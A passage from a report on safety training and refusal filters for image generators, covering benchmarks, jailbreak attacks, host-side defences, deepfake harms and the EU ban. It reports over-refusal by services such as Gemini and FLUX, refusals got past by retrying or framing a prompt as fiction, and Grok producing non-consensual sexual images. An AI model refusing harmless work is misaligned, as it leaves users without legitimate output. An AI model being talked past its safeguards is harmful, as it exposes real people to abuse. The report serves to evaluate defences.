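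One preference-trained model, AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1, had a TIFA score of 75.9, compared with 79.1 for the original model. Its score fell most on questions about actions, from 72.3 to 66.9, but rose slightly on counting, from 69.7 to 70.8. SAGE scored about the same overall, 75.7, and blocked more attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time against SAGE and 36.5% against AlignGuard. But that comparison favours SAGE, which targeted only nudity, while AlignGuard also covers six other categories.

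A loss of about three points on TIFA is smaller than the losses from most of the erasure methods that blocked attacks well, though it was measured on only one model. Training on unrelated harmless prompts may avoid this loss. AlignGuard doesn't include such prompts, and they probably account for most of SafeDiffusion-R1's gain on GenEval.

### Harmless pictures of bodies

TIFA mostly covers everyday categories, such as animals, food and colours, so a good score doesn't show that a model can still draw an anatomical diagram or a classical nude. Safety training is more likely to degrade images of subjects close to the forbidden content. After Clark and colleagues trained a model with a nudity classifier, it responded to the word "swimsuit" by drawing garments without people. Kumar and colleagues warn that the strictest version of SafeDiffusion-R1 may affect subjects related to nudity.

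Chen and colleagues measured a related effect by counting body parts with NudeNet. They took the percentage by which each method reduced detections of breasts, genitalia and buttocks, and subtracted the percentage for other parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. A method that removes 90% of the first group and 80% of the second scores 10 points. A high score means that the method removes sexual body parts much more than others.

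No method was very selective. SLD had the largest difference, 12.0 points at its medium setting, but only 3.8 at its maximum setting. The difference was 10.3 points for ESD-x and 3.5 for MACE. SalUn, which uses unsafe pictures to learn which weights to change, had a difference of −6.4 points, meaning it removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than genitalia. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on unsafe pictures led the model to associate the whole body with nudity.

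The measure has weaknesses. A method that removes nothing scores zero, the same as one that removes every body part. If a model puts clothes on a nude figure, the belly disappears along with the breasts, which may be what the developer wanted. A better test would use prompts in which bare skin is appropriate, such as a swimmer or a patient with a rash, and check whether the model still draws it.

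*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests how erasing a concept affects related ones, such as whether erasing "car" also removes "red car". It covers only objects and excludes methods that fine-tune the model.

### When a service refuses a harmless prompt

Commercial image services sometimes refuse harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky. The prompts cover nine categories, including privacy, copyright, discrimination, sexual content and violence. One asks for a tutorial on "setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft", a video game.

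Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, wrote most of the prompts by turning harmless questions from an existing safety dataset into image requests, then removed any it judged harmful. People checked samples of the remaining prompts and judged more than 92% harmless in every category. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The refusal rates are therefore for borderline requests and give little indication of how often ordinary users are refused.

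The researchers tested five systems on 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful versions of them. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or draws a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an image filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through the programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
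| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and broad groups of categories. But the API version of DALL-E 3 refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and still responded more safely to harmful ones. The large gap between the API and ChatGPT versions of DALL-E 3 suggests that refusals depend heavily on the filters around a model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT version was filtered more strictly.

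FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones (72.5% versus 58.4%). One refused prompt asked for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, while its harmful counterpart, which showed real smugglers doing the same, was not refused.

OVERT would miss most over-suppression in safety-trained models. It counts a response as a refusal only if the system returns no image or a black one, but a model trained with AlignGuard or SDD generates a different image instead. Cheng and colleagues excluded such models because they consider each method too narrow. Asking TIFA-style questions about the images these models generate from OVERT's prompts would reveal the substitutions.

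Their experiment with prompt rewriting gives some idea of how often silent changes can alter what a user asked for. They had Gemini rephrase harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66% kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused half of them.

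### Refusals that affect particular groups

Over-refusal can also make some groups of people harder to depict. Cheng and colleagues mention 2024 reports that Google's Gemini refused to draw white people but accepted similar requests for other groups. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's newer Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of the prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of all requests.

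Some of these prompts contain stereotypes, so a refusal may be reasonable. But *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) also lists neutral prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused on all three attempts, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women." The refusals also make bias harder to measure, because the model's average bias score covers only the prompts it answered.

GPT Image 2 also refused a harmless prompt in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. The prompt asked for a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. The researchers got past some of the tools' refusals by trying again, and past others by adding that the content was fictional.

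## How far does safety training prevent misuse?

The value of safety training depends on who uses the model and who controls the computer it runs on. A user may come across an unsafe image by accident, try to get one from a company's hosted service, or download the weights and run the model on their own computer.

### Unsafe images that nobody asked for

Ordinary prompts carry little risk of accidentally producing an unsafe image, about 1% in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments. The risk is higher with prompts like those in I2P. Their wording is often innocent, so a prompt filter has little to detect, and an image filter or the model itself has to prevent unsafe images. AlignGuard lowered the inappropriate probability (IP) of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these prompts from 0.36 to 0.11.

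Image filters also miss some unsafe pictures. The classifier in *GuardPaint*, the system that repaints unsafe regions, missed 22% of nude pictures and 11% of violent ones in its own test set. Suppose a service's filter misses 22% of unsafe pictures, and its users send 100 prompts like those in I2P. The original model would generate 36 unsafe pictures, and about 8 would get past the filter. After safety training, it would generate 11, and 2 or 3 would get past. The filter would also block about 9 pictures instead of 28, so more users would receive a usable picture.

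This calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of unsafe pictures before and after training. It may catch a smaller share afterwards. If the developer chose the training pictures with a similar classifier, the unsafe pictures that remain may be the ones such classifiers miss.

### A determined user of a hosted service

Some users try to get past the defences. To imitate them, Liu and colleagues rewrote test prompts from CoProV2 with four automatic attacks. The table shows IP on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the unaltered prompts in the first row.

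| Attack | No safety training | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard resisted the attacks well. Ring-A-Bell, the most effective attack, raised AlignGuard's IP only to 0.12, but nearly doubled ESD-u's. MMA and P4D were weak attacks in this test, since their prompts produced fewer unsafe images on the unprotected model than the plain prompts did. Resisting them is therefore little evidence that AlignGuard would resist a skilled attacker. Liu and colleagues also do not say whether they tuned the attacks against the safety-trained model, which would make the test harder.

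By contrast, attacks on AlignGuard succeeded 36.5% of the time in Yousaf and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different base model, prompts and detector, so the two results don't contradict each other, but 0.12 is not an upper limit.

A low rate of unsafe images also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 12% chance of producing an unsafe image and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts work repeatedly and others never do. Still, safety training alone cannot stop a persistent user, whereas a host can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

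### Defences that a host can add

A host can also check each request and picture and leave the model alone. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, argue for this with a simple bound. Let $u^*(c)$ be the average unsafety score, between 0 and 1, of the original model's images for the prompt $c$, and let $u(c)$ be the average after some safety measure. Then

$$u(c) \ge u^*(c) - \mathrm{TV}(c),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(c)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and the changed system give to any set of images. If 40% of the original images for a prompt are unsafe and the target is 5%, the two systems must differ by at least 0.35 on that prompt. If only 1% are unsafe, they need not differ at all. The bound holds for every safety measure, including safety training. It implies that a change on harmless prompts is a cost without a matching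 benefit, and methods that alter the weights risk such changes.

SPOT therefore rewrites only risky prompts:

1. A language model estimates how risky the prompt is and proposes several rewrites.
2. The program picks the rewrite $c'$ with the lowest value of $d(c, c') + \alpha \max(0,\ \hat u(c') - \tau)$. Here $d$ measures how far the rewrite is from the original in meaning, $\hat u$ is the estimated risk, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it.
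3. The image model draws a picture from the chosen prompt.
4. A vision-language model checks the picture. If its unsafety score is above $\tau$, the program starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

For example, with $\tau = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 2$, a rewrite at a distance of 0.2 with an estimated risk of 0.3 scores 0.7. Another at a distance of 0.5 with an estimated risk of 0.04 scores 0.5. SPOT chooses the second because it has the lower score, even though it changes the prompt more.

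On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT had an IP of 0.06 on I2P and 0.04 on the CoProV2 test prompts. Its IP never exceeded 0.06 under the four attacks that Liu and colleagues used. These values are close to the lowest possible. SPOT left 97.7% of 3,000 COCO captions unchanged, and FID rose only from 32.34 to 32.46. On the same captions, Lee and colleagues measured an FID of 38.82 for AlignGuard, a much larger change than the 1.2 points in AlignGuard's own tests, though the two papers evidently computed FID differently.

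SPOT took an average of 0.38 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 1.93 seconds when the vision-language model checked every candidate. But for 3.6% of prompts, no picture passed the check and SPOT returned its last attempt. A service could return nothing instead. Lee and colleagues describe SPOT as one layer among several and recommend human review where the stakes are high.

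GuardPaint intervenes later, while the image is being generated, and its recommended setting checks the image at the last two denoising steps. A classifier marks the suspicious region, and a second image model generates five candidate replacements for it. GuardPaint uses the best candidate only if it is safer than the original and meets minimum scores for visual quality and fit to the prompt. If none qualifies, GuardPaint leaves the unsafe image unchanged.

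The size of the benefit varied a great deal between models and attacks.

| Model | Attack | Success without GuardPaint | Success with GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The researchers took the rates without GuardPaint from a published benchmark instead of measuring them in the same runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Repairs are also slow, with each checked step that needs repainting taking 7 to 8 seconds on the older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

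GuardPaint detects only nudity and violence, so it would let a racist caricature through. It can also be too strict. One of the "adversarial" prompts in *GuardPaint* is for an oil painting of a nude Greek marble sculpture, an ordinary subject in art. Nobody has tested GuardPaint against an attacker who knows the classifier and tries to fool it.

SPOT and GuardPaint both leave the image model unchanged. Their results are for models without added safety training, so it is unknown how much such training would add to either method. The gain may be small if a host already rewrites risky prompts and checks every picture.

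### After the weights are published

Someone who downloads a model can leave out SPOT and GuardPaint as easily as an ordinary filter, so the only protection left is in the model's weights.

Liu and colleagues intend AlignGuard mainly for this situation. A developer could publish the original weights $W$ and the trained LoRA $\Delta W$ as separate files, but a user could then leave out the LoRA and have the original model back. They therefore recommend adding the two together and publishing only the sum:

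$$W' = W + \Delta W$$

Nobody can subtract $\Delta W$ without knowing it. Liu and colleagues claim that this makes the safety training hard to reverse "without re-training".

The paper does not test this claim. Merging hides the original weights only if the developer has never published them, and the three models in the paper's experiments (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL) were already public. A user who wanted the unsafe version could use the original release. The claim also does not cover retraining, which is the main risk.

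Fine-tuning after release can restore content that safety training removed, because safety training leaves most of what the model has learned in place and further training can shift the weights again. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model became less safe after further training on harmless pictures. That model had no safety training of the kind AlignGuard provides, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can wear away protection even when nobody intends harm.

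People often fine-tune published models. Of the ten popular models that Schneider and Hagendorff tested in 2024, the five from Civit AI, a site where users share their own versions, were less safe than the five from Hugging Face. A moderation service passed 55% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3, the safest model, but only 18% of those from Epic Realism, a version from Civit AI. The models also differ in age and quality, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

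Testing a model with adversarial prompts does not show whether fine-tuning would undo its safety training, because the prompts leave the weights unchanged. A developer who wants to publish a model would have to measure IP again after typical kinds of fine-tuning. No one has yet done this for AlignGuard. It can reasonably be expected to protect people who use the published model unchanged, including those who would otherwise come across unsafe images by accident, but there is no evidence that it would stop someone willing to retrain the model.

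### Consent is not visible in a picture

Better training would not solve every problem, because some harms do not depend on how a picture looks. A realistic nude picture of a real woman who never agreed to it can do serious harm, but nothing in the pixels distinguishes it from a picture of an invented adult. A preference pair contains only two pictures and a prompt, so it cannot teach a model to reject the first kind of picture and accept the second.

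A picture can be harmful without being explicit. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) describes fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which some of her opponents passed off as real. A nudity detector that counts only exposed genitals would not flag such a picture, and AlignGuard's procedure could use a similar one as the safe image in a training pair.

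Schneider and Hagendorff needed a second classifier because the moderation service could detect sexual or violent content but not recognisable celebrities. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed little risk here. The most common compromising pictures showed public figures smoking or gambling, each in about 8% of the images for such prompts. But a lack of skill, rather than any safeguard, limited the models, and they warned that the risk could grow as models became more realistic.

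According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to millions of sexual images of people who had not consented, including minors. Entrevue does not explain how the number was calculated. Attack of the Fanboy reports that X announced new limits on Grok's image tool after the backlash and that several countries restricted access to X.

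"Nudification" tools of this kind usually start from a photograph of the victim, whereas the studies of safety training described so far test pictures made from text. Removing a person's face from a model would not protect them if the user supplies the face in a photograph. It is also impractical for every private person, since CePU needed separate training to remove a single celebrity's face.

A developer could train the model never to draw nudity. This would remove the worst outcomes without the developer needing to know who has consented, but it would also block legitimate images in art and medicine. A service that hosts the model has more options because it can restrict the editing of photographs of people, ask for proof of consent and act on complaints.

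### Examples that nobody may make

Most safety training needs unsafe examples, but making or keeping child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries. This makes it difficult to train a model not to produce such material, even though everyone agrees that it should not.

AlignGuard and DUO would need these pictures as the rejected half of each pair. ESD, SDD and SafeDiffusion-R1 need no image collection, but they generate pictures of the unwanted content during training. The usual test has the same problem, because someone has to generate the images before a classifier can check them.

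The EU's ban on AI systems that generate this material now covers their use as well as their sale. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the ban is subject to a "without right" defence under each member state's law, which concerns whether a person was legally entitled to act. Whether a developer may lawfully test a model for such output could therefore depend on the country.

Developers can reduce the risk indirectly by removing the material from the training data. Schneider and Hagendorff point out that researchers found it in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Filtering alone is not enough, as Friedrich and colleagues found for unsafe images in general. Developers can also suppress nudity in general and test for it with prompts about adults. A good result would suggest that illegal output is less likely, but the test would not measure how often the model produces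 it.

Another possibility is to work only with text. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, learned a safety direction in a language model and carried it over to an image model. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with an unsafe prompt $x_i^-$ and a safe counterpart $x_i^+$. With $h(x)$ for the language model's vector for a prompt, averaged over its words, the direction is the average difference:

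$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big)$$

The image model's text encoder uses a different vector space, so the direction $v$ has to be translated into it. Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted a simple mapping from one set of vectors to the other. They applied this mapping to $v$, adjusted the length of the result, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$, and added it to the encoder's output. They gave the image model no unsafe text or pictures while preparing the method.

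The table shows results on I2P, judged by NudeNet and Q16, for two mappings of a direction from the language model Llama 3.1. One mapping only rotates the vectors, and the other is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

| Image model | Direction added | Unsafe images | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | None | 30.7% | 0.319 | 29.2 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Random | 28.1% | 0.313 | 31.8 |
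| FLUX.1 Schnell | Safety, by rotation | 3.8% | 0.308 | 34.4 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Safety, by regression | 11.0% | 0.306 | 35.5 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | None | 30.4% | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Random | 17.1% | 0.274 | 45.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Safety, by rotation | 0.2% | 0.249 | 73.5 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Safety, by regression | 10.5% | 0.287 | 42.2 |

On FLUX.1 Schnell, the translated safety direction removed almost 90% of the unsafe images and moderately reduced image quality. A random direction had almost no effect, so the translated direction does carry information about safety. It also worked better than a direction learned from unsafe prompts in the image model's own encoder; with that direction, 8.5% of images were still unsafe.

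The unsafe rate can be misleading on its own, as with Z-Image-Turbo. A random direction removed 44% of that model's unsafe images simply by disturbing the pictures. The 0.2% unsafe rate came with an FID of 73.5, so much of the reduction probably reflects damaged images.

Poppi and colleagues did not test the method on child sexual abuse material, and any such test would again require generated images. Because the steering happens while the model runs, it helps those who host the model more than it restrains people who have the weights and can turn it off.

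### What the EU ban requires

EU product law prohibits selling, deploying or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The regulation that added these bans to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

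William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) sets out the details. The ban on intimate images covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person, and excludes cartoon-like or physically impossible pictures. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

- The system's purpose is to generate the prohibited material.
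- Such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct reported misuse.

A general image generator falls under the second case. The ability to draw a nude person is not illegal in itself, so the generator's legality depends on the provider's safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, mention cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a complaints procedure. Safety training like that described here would presumably count as such a measure. William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone.

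If brief fine-tuning brings the removed content back in a model with published weights, it is debatable whether that is a "significant technical modification" under this test. The untested claim that merged safety training is hard to reverse could then become a legal question. The provider must also correct reported misuse, but it can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

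National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rules. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

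Critics expect gaps in enforcement, because some national authorities may lack the legal powers they need and services based outside the EU will be hard to reach. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Attack of the Fanboy, objects that victims have to show they are identifiable in the picture. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, argues that whoever makes or shares such an image should have to prove consent, so that the victim doesn't have to prove there was none.
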